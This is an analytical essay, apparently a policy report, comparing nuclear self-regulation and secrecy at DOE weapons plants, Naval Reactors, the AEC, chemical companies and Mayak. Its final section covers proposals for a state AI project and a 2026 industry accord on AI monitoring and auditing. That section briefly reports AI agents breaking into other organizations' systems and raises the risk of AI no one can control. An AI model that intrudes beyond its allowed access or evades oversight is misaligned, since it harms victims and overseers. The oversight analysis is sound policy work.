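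The department never made the change. O'Leary left office in January 1997, and late that year DOE announced a two-year pilot instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would inspect six to ten DOE sites as though it regulated them. The two agencies would then jointly decide whether the change was worthwhile, so DOE could still block it.

GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) criticized the pilot while it was under way. DOE had picked no high-risk, complex or defense facilities and had not planned a joint trial with OSHA to find out where the two regulators would overlap. GAO thought the results would give managers little of the information they needed.

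In the end the commission examined three places: the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a radiochemical facility at Oak Ridge and a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River. It concluded in 1999 that it could handle most of the issues under its existing system and that the facilities would need few changes. DOE argued from the same inspections that the costs and unresolved questions outweighed the benefits, and Secretary Bill Richardson dropped the plan.

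The commission's success in the pilot was weak evidence about the weapons sites, because a laboratory in Berkeley is much easier to license than a leaking tank farm or a plutonium plant. In 1999 Congress was also preoccupied with allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, and it responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that has run the weapons work since 2000. The concern about spying probably made it harder to argue for letting more outsiders in.

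### A board with one member

DiNunno's alternative, internal regulation monitored by the DNFSB, is roughly the system that remained. It needs a working board, but since January 31, 2025 the board has not had the three members it needs for a quorum. DNFSB (2025) announced the loss of its quorum when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers left in October when his term ended, and Patricia Lee has been the only member since. Her term runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

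The vacancies predate the current administration. The board has not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). In *DOE Again Denies Access to DNFSB at Nuclear Weapons Facilities* (August 2026), the campaign group Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety urged the public to demand new appointments. The version republished by nuclear-news, *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), blames recent administrations of both parties.

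Congress accidentally made it easier for the board to lose its members. A defense law for fiscal year 2020 strengthened the board's right to information but also barred members, in most cases, from staying past the end of their terms, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Without that restriction, Summers might have been able to stay until a successor arrived. A President who disliked the board could now disable it by not nominating new members.

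Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold public hearings. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without one, the board could offer "only nonbinding advice," in GAO's words. The phrase is a little misleading, because DOE was always free to reject a recommendation. The difference is that the law requires the secretary to answer a formal recommendation, which puts any rejection and the reasons for it on the record, while DOE can leave ordinary advice unanswered.

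Officials at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) had told the Government Accountability Office that the Department of Energy (DOE) might take their letters less seriously without a full board behind them. By April 2026, some career officials at DOE were citing the board's lack of a quorum as their reason for not replying, according to a DNFSB letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. The board replied that DOE's legal duty to cooperate did not depend on the number of board members, and that the law let the board delegate certain functions to its staff, who have carried on working.

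Staff are the board's main resource, and GAO thought the board was not planning for them well enough. In 2025 GAO recommended that the board's workforce plan state who was responsible for each goal, how they would meet it and by when. The board has also worried about staffing at DOE, and in July 2025 it asked for a briefing every six months on changes in the department's workforce. A year later it had received no response.

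The funding lapse in fiscal year 2026 showed why that matters. The NNSA furloughed most of its federal employees, for the first time in recent history, while its contractors continued nuclear operations. Federal employees called facility representatives normally watch the contractors day by day. Six of the seven field offices eventually kept some of these representatives at work, but not necessarily where the contractors were busiest. DNFSB wrote to Wright on April 22, 2026, that some contractors did significant work with little daily oversight. The board kept its own inspectors on duty throughout the lapse.

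Inspectors still find safety problems. In June 2026 a glovebox caught fire at the Los Alamos plutonium plant, which is expanding its production of bomb cores. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the board told Congress this was the fourth preventable glovebox fire there since 2023. Most of the plant's gloveboxes lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require, and Rocky Flats burned twice because it lacked similar equipment. Unlike with the Rocky Flats fires, the public learned about the Los Alamos fire within weeks, from someone other than the operator. But nobody outside DOE can order the department to install the equipment.

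### What DOE has refused to show the board

The board needs access even more than it needs a quorum, and the law seems to grant it broad access. The energy secretary must provide "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information the board considers necessary. The secretary can deny access to anyone who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for the job.

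DOE tried to narrow the board's access to information in 2018 with an order asserting that the department could decide what the board needed to see. Congress amended the law in response, GAO found that the order was an inappropriate attempt to take over the board's decision, and DOE revised it. DOE and DNFSB signed an agreement on access in 2022. In July 2025, DNFSB told Congress that DOE had not refused it any information in the previous six months. In January 2026, it reported delays but no formal refusals.

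On March 10, 2026, two senior DOE officials sent new instructions to field managers. They described the board as an advisory body that had at times exceeded its authority, and told managers to protect the "deliberative prerogatives" of the President and the secretary. Managers were not to give the board draft safety standards. If they thought a request might fall outside the board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and its lawyers.

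DOE has a case for limiting the board's access. The board cannot direct operations, and its authority covers only defense nuclear facilities, while sites such as Nevada's also contain other buildings. Officials may also discuss drafts more frankly if outsiders will not see them.

The board has the stronger argument on the text of the law, though. The law lets the board judge what access is necessary. The 2020 amendment also forbids the board to publish deliberative information, such as drafts, a restriction that would make little sense if the board could not receive it. The DOE officials were right that the safety of atomic weapons is outside the board's functions, but they left out the next sentence of the statute, which entitles the board to any weapons information it needs for its own work.

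The effects were quick. In its July 10, 2026 report to Congress, the DNFSB called its problems with access "the most significant in its history" and listed eight explicit refusals in six months.

| What the board asked for | Reason DOE gave |
|---|---|
| To listen to the NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | The call is for NNSA staff and contractors only |
| Safety and operations reports from the Nevada field office | Provided, with material on other facilities blacked out |
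| Nevada's schedule of safety reviews | Provided, with similar deletions |
| Weekly reports from the Y-12 plant | They contain deliberative information |
| To observe planning meetings on repairs and upgrades | The meetings precede decisions and largely concern other facilities |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | They are for internal use |
| To observe meetings on subcritical experiments, which test plutonium without a self-sustaining chain reaction | An internal review decided against it |
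| Schedules of those experiments | They go beyond the board's mission |

The Pantex refusal is especially hard to defend. DOE had permanently exempted two projects from its own basic nuclear safety rules, and it withheld its reasoning from the board, which wanted to see whether the technical grounds were sound.

Delay can block a review as effectively as refusal. The board's staff were reviewing the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, because a stray current could be very dangerous, and had asked for 33 documents. On March 11, the day after the date on the new instructions, the NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. By July it had still not given an answer, and the board could not complete the review.

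In all eight refusals, DOE withheld information on administrative grounds, without claiming that it was classified. Officials decided that a document was internal, a draft, or not the board's concern. This differs from the Restricted Data rules that hid Hanford's releases, and in one respect it is harder to contest, because a security clearance lets an inspector read a classified document but does not help with one that DOE calls predecisional.

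In April 2026, staff from the board and its inspector general raised the Nevada office's refusals of access with the office's lawyer (DNFSB, *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026*, 2026). The board still lacked full access there in late November, according to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026).

### Safety rules that companies saw before the public

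DOE was also rewriting many of its safety rules. The board asked to see draft changes to the regulation that protects workers from radiation. It also asked for a memorandum on removing from all DOE rules the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable," not merely below the legal limit. By July 2026 it had received neither. DOE had also stopped using the system through which its safety experts and the board had commented on drafts.

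The public knows more about the new rules for experimental reactors because journalists obtained them. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order calling for at least three such reactors to be running by July 4, 2026, and DOE set up a Reactor Pilot Program to meet the deadline. DOE had previously applied its own rules to a few experimental reactors on government land, without the public process that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission follows for commercial ones. The program extended DOE's rules to a larger group of commercial designs, several under construction outside the national laboratories.

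Over the following months DOE rewrote more than a dozen of the orders that govern such reactors and shared them with the ten companies in the program. The public did not learn of the new orders until January, when NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) described them. DOE had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. It had loosened groundwater protections, reduced security and record-keeping requirements, removed at least one key safety role, and raised the radiation dose a worker could receive before an official accident investigation was required.

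DOE replied that cutting unnecessary regulation would encourage innovation "without jeopardizing safety." It said it had shown early copies to the companies as part of an "iterative effort" to design a faster review. But the copies NPR saw were marked "Approved," not as drafts.

Christopher Hanson, whom Trump had dismissed from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025 after four years as its chairman, thought that relaxing standards in secret was a poor way to earn the public trust nuclear power would need. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, feared for the safety of the reactors. Page counts are a crude measure of safety, and some of the lost pages may have been redundant. The change to the threshold for investigations is more worrying because the department will learn less from its own mistakes.

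DOE put the orders online by late February, the laboratory that runs the program told NPR in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Lyman called the publication "long overdue" in NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). None of the orders had been classified, but DOE had not published them even though companies were already building to them.

In early February the department also created an exclusion that lets advanced reactors avoid a full environmental review. "Making America Unsafe Again," a report in the left-leaning outlet Common Dreams, quotes DOE as saying that it would still analyze each reactor, using earlier reviews of similar technology. Lyman objected that there was little experience with most of the designs because they had existed only on paper.

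DOE's decisions on these reactors may also matter when the companies apply for commercial licenses. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that lets applicants rely on analyses and test data from DOE's reactor programs, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026). The commission says it will still judge the safety of each commercial project independently.

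## How much of the harm self-regulation and secrecy explain

Hanford and Rocky Flats were secret, regulated themselves and left heavy contamination. But the plants also handled unusually dangerous materials, often in a hurry, at a time when hardly anyone regulated industrial waste. Any of these conditions might account for the damage. One way to separate the causes is to compare the plants with organizations that shared only some of these conditions.

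| Case | Classified? | Who made and enforced the safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons plants | Yes | The agency that owned them |
| Naval Reactors | Yes | The program itself |
| US commercial reactors before 1975 | Mostly not | The AEC, which also promoted them |
| US chemical plants before 1976 | No | For waste, almost nobody |
| Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant | Yes, including its existence | The ministry that ran it |

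### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for three decades, according to WTOP's *America 250* (2026), and the first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. At the end of 2024 the office was operating 97 reactors. Its reactors had run for a combined 7,600 years or more, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025).

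According to WTOP, the program has had no reactor accident that killed anyone at sea, though this depends a little on what counts as a reactor accident. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard. The Navy thought a burst pipe had probably flooded the engine room, but the reactor also seems to have shut down, which would have left the crew without the power to drive back to the surface.

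Rickover held posts in the Navy and the AEC at the same time, so one man was responsible for the reactors in both. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the arrangement in an executive order (Reagan Library, 1982). One director heads both offices for eight years, and the secretaries of energy and the Navy can cut the term short only if they agree. The director has direct access to both secretaries, is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, and writes and enforces the program's radiation rules, including those that protect the public. Congress put the order into law in 1984, and a December 2025 provision keeps it in force until Congress changes it (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

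Naval Reactors is even more self-regulated than DOE's weapons plants now are, because the DNFSB has no authority over it. Neither does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If self-regulation and secrecy were enough to cause serious harm, Naval Reactors should have caused some.

In 1989 a House subcommittee chairman asked GAO to investigate after allegations about the Knolls laboratory in New York. GAO (1991) spent 13 months on the investigation and sent a memorandum inviting more than 4,000 people who worked at Knolls to report problems outside working hours. Its staff read more than 1,700 incident reports from the naval reactor program's nine land-based training reactors and found no accident that had damaged fuel in 247 years of combined operation. Exposure records going back to 1967 showed nobody above the federal limit of 5 rem a year.

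Many of the incident reports concerned trivial events, such as a student pulling out the wrong fuses. The laboratories' managers told GAO that they concentrated on minor faults to avoid major ones. The program's field offices also carried out 919 formal audits in three years. At Savannah River, by contrast, staff left out events they considered insignificant, and most of the significant ones never reached headquarters through the normal channel.

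GAO was usually a severe critic of DOE. GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (1986) found groundwater contaminated above proposed standards at eight of nine nuclear defense sites. *Attention to Health and Safety Needed at Pantex* (1991) repeated the call GAO had been making since 1981 for independent safety oversight of the weapons plants. Yet when GAO (1991) testified about Naval Reactors, it said it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program in DOE." A lenient auditor is therefore unlikely to explain the better assessment of Naval Reactors.

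It probably doesn't come from the contractors either. General Electric ran Knolls for Naval Reactors and had run Hanford for the AEC. The worst contamination at Knolls dates from 1950 to 1954, before Naval Reactors was involved there, when the AEC used two buildings for research on separating plutonium. The research contaminated both buildings, and drums of radioactive sludge leaked into the soil.

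The way Naval Reactors is organized is a better explanation. A director who approves a shortcut in the first year will probably still be in charge when it fails, whereas the Department of Energy (DOE) manager at Rocky Flats signed a permit application in his first week without reading it. Naval Reactors also employed about 300 engineers to review reactor designs and modifications, so it could check what its contractors told it. DOE's *Powering the Navy* lists the fact that the crew live a short walk from the reactor among the reasons naval components have to meet stricter standards than civilian ones. A submarine with a broken reactor also cannot fight, so safety and the mission usually require the same thing. At a separation plant, a leak could hurt people miles away and decades later without slowing production.

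Having operators live beside a reactor is not enough on its own to make it safe. Between 1957 and 1976 the Army ran eight small reactors to power remote bases. According to *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025), the AEC reviewed a hazard report on each one internally and approved it without telling the public. In January 1961 one of these reactors, a training reactor in Idaho called SL-1, killed all three of its operators after one of them pulled the main control rod out too far. The control rods had been sticking for weeks. The Army's operators had as much to lose as the Navy's, but they didn't have Rickover's organization to support them.

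#### Criticism of the program

Naval Reactors' record on chemicals looks much more like everyone else's. Knolls and its Kesselring training site buried acids, solvents and other chemicals in landfills until 1978. At the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, GAO reported a solvent in the groundwater at levels above the drinking water standard, although nobody drank the water. In 1986 sailors spent three months removing asbestos at Kesselring in air that exceeded the federal asbestos limit. The program's own investigators blamed basic weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. Asbestos dust had also come up when GAO (1980) investigated 17 allegations by two former instructors at another Navy training reactor.

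The program also kept more secret than its military purpose required. GAO's auditors picked out 11 classified documents that they thought should not have been classified, and the program's own reviewers agreed about six. One of the 11 described a mild electric shock from a vending machine. GAO found no sign that officials were using classification to hide problems, but it thought the secrecy had made the public suspicious.

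The public still relies heavily on what the program publishes about itself. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), written by people who work for the program, reports that its ships and bases have released less than 0.002 curies a year near shore since 1971. That figure covers only long-lived isotopes that emit gamma rays, so it omits tritium and carbon-14, which the program puts at less than 200 and less than 100 curies a year. Both are much less hazardous per curie, and ships release nearly all the tritium far out at sea, so the omission matters less than it may seem. EPA has surveyed American harbors in the past, with results that Mueller and colleagues describe as consistent with the Navy's.

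The comparison also unfairly favors the Navy, because its program was not responsible for the dirtiest step, dissolving used fuel, which caused most of the damage at Hanford. Navy reactors keep their fission products sealed inside the fuel. The program shipped its used fuel to Idaho, where a different DOE plant dissolved it to recover the uranium.

### Commercial reactors under the AEC

The AEC both promoted and licensed private nuclear power stations from 1954 until Congress broke it up. Most of this work was unclassified, so it gives some idea of what a conflict of interest does when secrecy is much weaker.

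In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the AEC's chairman had already told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking. The commission refused to give the panel's report to Michigan's governor and offered it to Congress's atomic energy committee only in confidence. It then approved a conditional construction permit by three votes to one. Ten years later the reactor, Fermi 1, partly melted, though hardly any radioactivity escaped.

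Congress responded within about a year. A 1957 law made the panel's reports on license applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. No such rule ever applied to a weapons plant.

The AEC's habits did not change much. In late 1970 and early 1971 its researchers in Idaho tested a small model of the emergency cooling system that is supposed to flood a reactor's core after a pipe breaks. Steam pressure forced about 90 percent of the emergency water out through the break before it reached the core. Nobody had expected this, though it proved little about real plants because the model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a real reactor. The agency had been diverting money from this kind of research to breeder reactors. It kept the results from the public and even from the congressional committee while its staff hurriedly wrote interim standards.

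The AEC published the interim standards in June 1971, and news about the tests soon caused an outcry. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the standards vague, and some of the AEC's own laboratory scientists had doubts. The agency agreed to public hearings, which took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim standards.

The AEC treated awkward safety findings about power stations much as it treated those about the weapons plants, but outsiders could find out about the power stations and force it to answer sooner. People living near the power stations also received much less radiation. Walker and Wellock note that in 1968 most power stations released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity they were allowed to put into water and less than 1 percent of what they were allowed to put into the air.

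Outside regulation does not fully explain that good record. The AEC was still the regulator in 1968, and in 1979, four years after the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over, about half the core of a commercial reactor at Three Mile Island melted. A strong containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity inside. Hanford's production reactors had no such building, although the AEC had been responsible for both kinds of reactor.

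Power stations are also easier to keep clean than separation plants. The closest commercial equivalent to Hanford's separation plants was at West Valley, New York, where a private company separated plutonium from used fuel between 1966 and 1972 under an AEC license. It produced about 600,000 gallons of high-level waste, and a leak sent strontium into the groundwater. The government is still cleaning up the site. Some of the contamination at Hanford therefore came from the chemistry, regardless of who owned the plant or how much the public knew.

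### The chemical industry

Private chemical companies had trade secrets but no power to classify their waste, and they polluted heavily anyway. Between 1942 and 1953, Hooker Chemical buried about 20,000 tons of waste in Love Canal, an old canal at Niagara Falls. It then sold the land to the local school board for a dollar, with a deed that included a warning about the chemicals. Families began leaving the neighborhood in 1978, after the chemicals had seeped into their basements.

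Some of these companies also worked for the AEC. While General Electric was running Hanford, two of its own factories in New York were discharging PCBs, long-lasting chemicals used as electrical insulation, into the Hudson River. EPA estimates that up to 1.3 million pounds reached the river by 1977. GE did this without classification to hide it, at about the same time as it was keeping quiet about Hanford's pollution of the Columbia River in Washington State.

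The date is less of an excuse in DuPont's case. The company, which built Hanford and ran Savannah River until 1989, tested tap water near its Teflon factory in West Virginia in 1984 and found C8, a chemical it used there. Most residents learned of this only around 2001, after a farmer's lawsuit had brought out the company's documents. In 1984 EPA had existed for 14 years, and federal law required companies to report substantial risks from their chemicals, but the agency could hardly act on test results it had never seen. DuPont later paid $16.5 million to settle EPA's complaint about its failure to report.

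These cases suggest that a company does not need classification to conceal a hazard. They are weaker evidence about self-regulation, because before the 1976 waste law chemical companies, like the weapons plants, more or less regulated their own waste burial. The main difference was that GE and DuPont had to pay much of the cost of their own cleanups and lawsuits, while the government indemnified them for Hanford. The prospect of paying did not stop them from polluting, and GAO's comparison with the Defense Department's contractors supports the same conclusion.

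### Mayak

The Soviet Union started making plutonium in 1948 at Mayak, in the southern Urals, using the same basic method as Hanford. The plant's town did not appear on public maps. Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak poured roughly 2.7 million curies of waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from, most of it by the end of 1951. Hanford had stored its most dangerous liquid waste in tanks from the start.

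Mayak later used tanks too. In September 1957 the cooling failed in one of them and the waste exploded, spreading about two million curies across the region. The authorities moved some 10,000 people over the next two years without telling them the real reason. Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than a thousand of the plant's early workers. Epidemiologists have found raised cancer rates among the Techa villagers, but nobody has shown the same among Hanford's neighbors.

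No Soviet court, newspaper or legislature could force an explanation. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled biologist, described the explosion in a British magazine in 1976, but the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. The CIA had known about the accident for years and kept quiet, which helped the Soviet government hide it.

Mayak did far more damage than Hanford, although both used the same technology for the same purpose and regulated themselves in secret, so those conditions alone did not determine the harm. The difference may be that American managers were more afraid of exposure than Soviet ones. AEC officials worried about lawsuits and bad publicity, which led them to classify embarrassing documents but also gave them a reason to reduce radioactive releases.

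The comparison can't show how much difference that fear made. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war and was trying to catch up with an enemy that already had the bomb. It built Mayak partly with prison labor and had much less money. Any of these could have made Mayak worse even if it had faced American courts.

### Haste, standards, ignorance and money

Haste is a good explanation of Hanford's first years, when the operators dissolved barely cooled fuel, but not of the 1960s, when the AEC was closing reactors and the drums at Rocky Flats were still leaking. Naval Reactors was also in an arms race, and it seems to have hurried without neglecting its reactors. But the rush to develop breeder reactors led the AEC to neglect safety research on power stations, which were less directly connected to the Soviet threat.

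Safety standards were lower everywhere at the time. The first American limit for radiation workers, recommended in 1934, was 0.1 roentgens a day, or about 30 a year for someone working six days a week. (For gamma rays, a roentgen is about the same as a rem.) Experts halved the limit in the 1940s and lowered it to an average of 5 rem a year around 1960. Over the same period, they gave up the idea that doses below the limit were harmless. So a conscientious manager in the 1940s could accept a dose that would now be illegal. But Hanford also exceeded limits that its own scientists had set, and the lower standards of the time cannot explain that.

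The planners of the Green Run may not have understood the danger of contaminated milk, which partly excuses them. Hanford's managers had confirmed the waste tank leaks by 1956, so limited knowledge does not excuse the delay over the tanks.

The weapons complex was rich, but its managers were reluctant to spend money on anything that did not produce weapons. DOE paid Rockwell large bonuses while refusing it money for shelters over the pondcrete boxes. Self-regulation was partly responsible for such shortages, since an outside regulator with real powers could have made DOE pay for the shelters. Naval Reactors could afford 300 engineers to review its designs partly because the same office set the safety rules and controlled the design work, and it chose to spend the money on checking.

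### How long insiders waited

It is fairer to judge the plants by how long people waited to act after recognizing a hazard than by later rules, because this holds them to their own standards. The plants of 1950 would usually fail by the rules of 1990. The dates below are approximate.

| Hazard | Insiders knew | They acted | The public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford: iodine from the stacks | 1943 | Mostly by 1947 | 1986 |
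| Hanford: leaking tanks | 1956 | Double-lined tanks from about 1970; transfer unfinished in 2026 | 1970s |
| Rocky Flats: leaking drums | 1959 to 1964 | 1967 to 1969 | 1970 |
| Naval Reactors: asbestos at Kesselring | 1986 | Within about a year | By 1991 |
| Commercial reactors: emergency cooling tests | Late 1970 | June 1971 | 1971 |
| DuPont: C8 in tap water | 1984 | After a 2004 settlement | About 2001 |
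| Mayak: waste in the Techa | 1951 | 1951 to about 1960 | About 1990 |

How quickly people acted depended a lot on how disruptive the remedy was. Hanford could easily cool its fuel for longer, but it still hasn't finished emptying its waste tanks. Rocky Flats changed its filters years before its sprinklers were ready. Even Naval Reactors was slow with big jobs. It decided in 1979 to improve the safety systems on its training reactors and expected to finish in 1991, 12 years later.

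Classification seems to have affected the last column more than the others. Hanford's neighbors waited about 40 years to learn about the iodine, and the Techa villagers waited about as long to learn about the contamination of the river. DuPont kept its secret for about 17 years, and the AEC could not hide the cooling tests for even one year. Secrecy therefore explains the long silence much better than it explains the releases.

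Secrecy also did harm. Hanford's neighbors could not protect themselves from iodine they didn't know about, and by the time the documents came out, nobody could measure the doses they had received.

Delay is an imperfect measure. Archives preserve the warnings that turned out to be right, while people forget the false alarms, so past managers look more foolish than they were. Some delays were also reasonable. For example, in 1957 nobody sold a fireproof filter that stopped plutonium well enough. The private examples come mostly from lawsuits, so most are cases in which a company had something to hide and was caught. A typical chemical company may have acted faster than DuPont.

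### How much of the blame belongs to self-regulation

Self-regulation probably explains little of the iodine that Hanford released in 1945. An outside regulator in the last year of the war would almost certainly have let the plant run, and might not have known what to ask for. But after about 1960 the AEC had enough plutonium, time to make repairs, and its own reports of the leaks. It is hard to explain why the agency took so long to deal with the tanks and drums without mentioning that no one could order it to.

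Even so, a regulator might not have solved the problem. EPA and Colorado had some authority over Rocky Flats in the 1980s and used very little of it. An outside regulator with the AEC's attitudes might have been as lenient with the weapons plants as the AEC was with the breeder reactor near Detroit.

It is hard to generalize from the Navy's success because Rickover's program had several advantages at once: long-serving directors, a large technical staff, crews beside the reactors and cleaner work. Only the Army's much smaller program had some of these advantages without the others, so it is impossible to tell which of them explain the Navy's success.

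The American cases are also closely related. The AEC owned the weapons plants, shared Naval Reactors with the Navy, approved the Army's reactors and licensed the commercial ones. GE was involved at Hanford, at Knolls and on the Hudson. Five or six cases with this much in common are not enough to estimate what percentage of the harm each cause explains.

They also leave out the most useful comparison, between weapons plants with and without an outside regulator that could license their nuclear work or shut it down. No American plant making nuclear weapons has ever had one. Britain comes closer to providing this comparison because in 1997 it put its bomb factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield under the inspectors who license civilian nuclear sites. But those factories were decades old by then, and Britain had stopped making new plutonium for weapons, so any improvement in their record since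 1997 could be due to the inspectors or to the easier work.

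## Proposals for a state AI project and who would check it

As of early December 2026, the US government had no publicly known project of its own to build the most advanced AI. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build it under voluntary safety commitments that no federal agency supervises. But a commission that advises Congress has called for a state AI project, and the government became much more involved in the companies' work during 2026.

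### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report urged Congress to start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

The comparison with the wartime project is loose, because no company was making atomic bombs in 1942 and the Army had to build an industry. Several companies are already building advanced AI, so the government would have to take over their work or hire them to do it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Defense Production Act might give it enough power to do this. The Act lets the President make companies accept contracts that promote the national defense, and control the supply of materials and services they depend on.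 If the government reserved most of the country's advanced computing for its own project, other companies could no longer train the largest models, even without being nationalized. The companies inside the project would then be in much the same position as General Electric at Hanford. Lawyers dispute whether the Act lets the government go that far without the approval of Congress or the courts.

### The arguments for and against one project

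Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project would be a good idea, though she gives reasons the government might want one. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance to find out how to make such a project less dangerous if the government went ahead.

The most concrete argument concerns theft. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. She cites a RAND Corporation report that found private companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined foreign state without government help. She points out that the government was closely involved in earlier technologies of similar importance, such as nuclear weapons and space exploration, while AI companies work with very little oversight. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at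 advanced AI, which had required companies to share their safety test results. The United States also has a strong interest in keeping authoritarian governments from developing advanced AI first.

Pausing might also be easier with a single project. A company that pauses its work today loses ground to its competitors. If the government controlled most of the computing, its decision to pause would bind everyone in the country.

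The main argument against a centralized project is that it would probably exist to win a race, and so would be unlikely to use its power to slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless or insecure project could do more damage to national security than leaving AI to the companies. An AI system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. Other countries might also threaten sabotage or military action as the project neared its goal. She lists "internal power grabs" among the emergencies the project should plan for, since a few officials would control an extraordinarily powerful technology.

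Secrecy is another objection. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent cases of AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems only because independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies or the victims disclosed them. Secrecy law would bind some of those people if the agents belonged to a classified project.

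Much of this disagreement depends on how hard alignment will be, meaning how hard it will be to make AI systems that are more capable than people behave as their makers intend. Nobody knows yet, and Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If it is easy, theft and foreign competition are the larger problems, and a centralized project looks attractive. If it is very hard, the most important thing about a project is whether anyone could make it stop. The proposals usually assume that the government would be better at this than the companies, but the AEC's record with its waste tanks is a reason for doubt.

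### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a state AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked the Manhattan Project when describing it. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Energy Secretary is in charge of combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and staff into one research system.

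The system is called the American Science and Security Platform. DOE is to use it to build scientific foundation models, which are large AI models trained on scientific data, and to link them to robotic laboratories. A model could then suggest an experiment, the robots could run it, and the results could go back into the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reports that the order gave DOE 120 days to catalog suitable datasets and that the administration expected new materials, semiconductors and energy technology to benefit national security.

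Genesis is a program for using AI in science. Its declared purpose is not to build AGI, and it leaves the leading companies in control of their own models. It matters here because it is in DOE. If the government later decided to build advanced AI itself, DOE would already have the computers, the data and a staff used to classified work. DOE still regulates its own nuclear safety, and it would presumably write the safety rules for its AI systems too.

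### What the companies have agreed to

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord in which the companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

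Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force. According to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise the companies. It also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report private.

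There is a case for starting this way, since the companies understand their systems better than any regulator does and detailed rules could soon be out of date. A requirement to have working controls, and to let someone test them, should last longer than a list of technical specifications. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, favors letting companies choose their auditors because this avoids the usual problems of government licensing. The institute also thinks the accord may be partly enforceable, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company that broke a public promise. That might work against a company that never hired an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust."

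The accord's signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. The companies are still setting them up. Trump's AI task force met the signatories on December 3 and agreed on some dates with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of December, and to adopt minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that day too.

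An auditor that depends on its client for work may hesitate to criticize it. In a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. DOE's field offices were in a similar position when they graded their contractors.

### Classified tests by the government

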